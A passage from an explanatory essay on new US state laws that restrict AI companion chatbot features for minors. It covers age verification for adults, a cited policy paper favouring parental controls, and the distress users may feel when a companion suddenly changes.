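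Children have a weaker claim to make such choices for themselves, which is why most of the new laws focus on them. But protecting children affects adults too. From January, companies in New York may offer the banned features only to people they have established are adults, and a user's word is not enough. Adults may therefore have to prove their age to keep a companion that remembers past conversations. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans, and favors relying on parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, though parental controls do little for children whose parents take no interest.

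The comfort people would lose is real, even if it may not last. The trial with texting students suggests that another person would help many people more than an AI companion does, but someone with nobody to text doesn't have that option. A company or state that takes away such a person's companion ought to offer something else.

Changing a companion suddenly can also distress users, as the grief over Replika's update showed. New York's law does not phase in the change, so on New Year's Day some teenagers may find that a companion they have confided in for a year no longer remembers them or calls itself their friend. Researchers could survey young users in New York and Pennsylvania this December and again in February to find out whether the protection itself did any harm.
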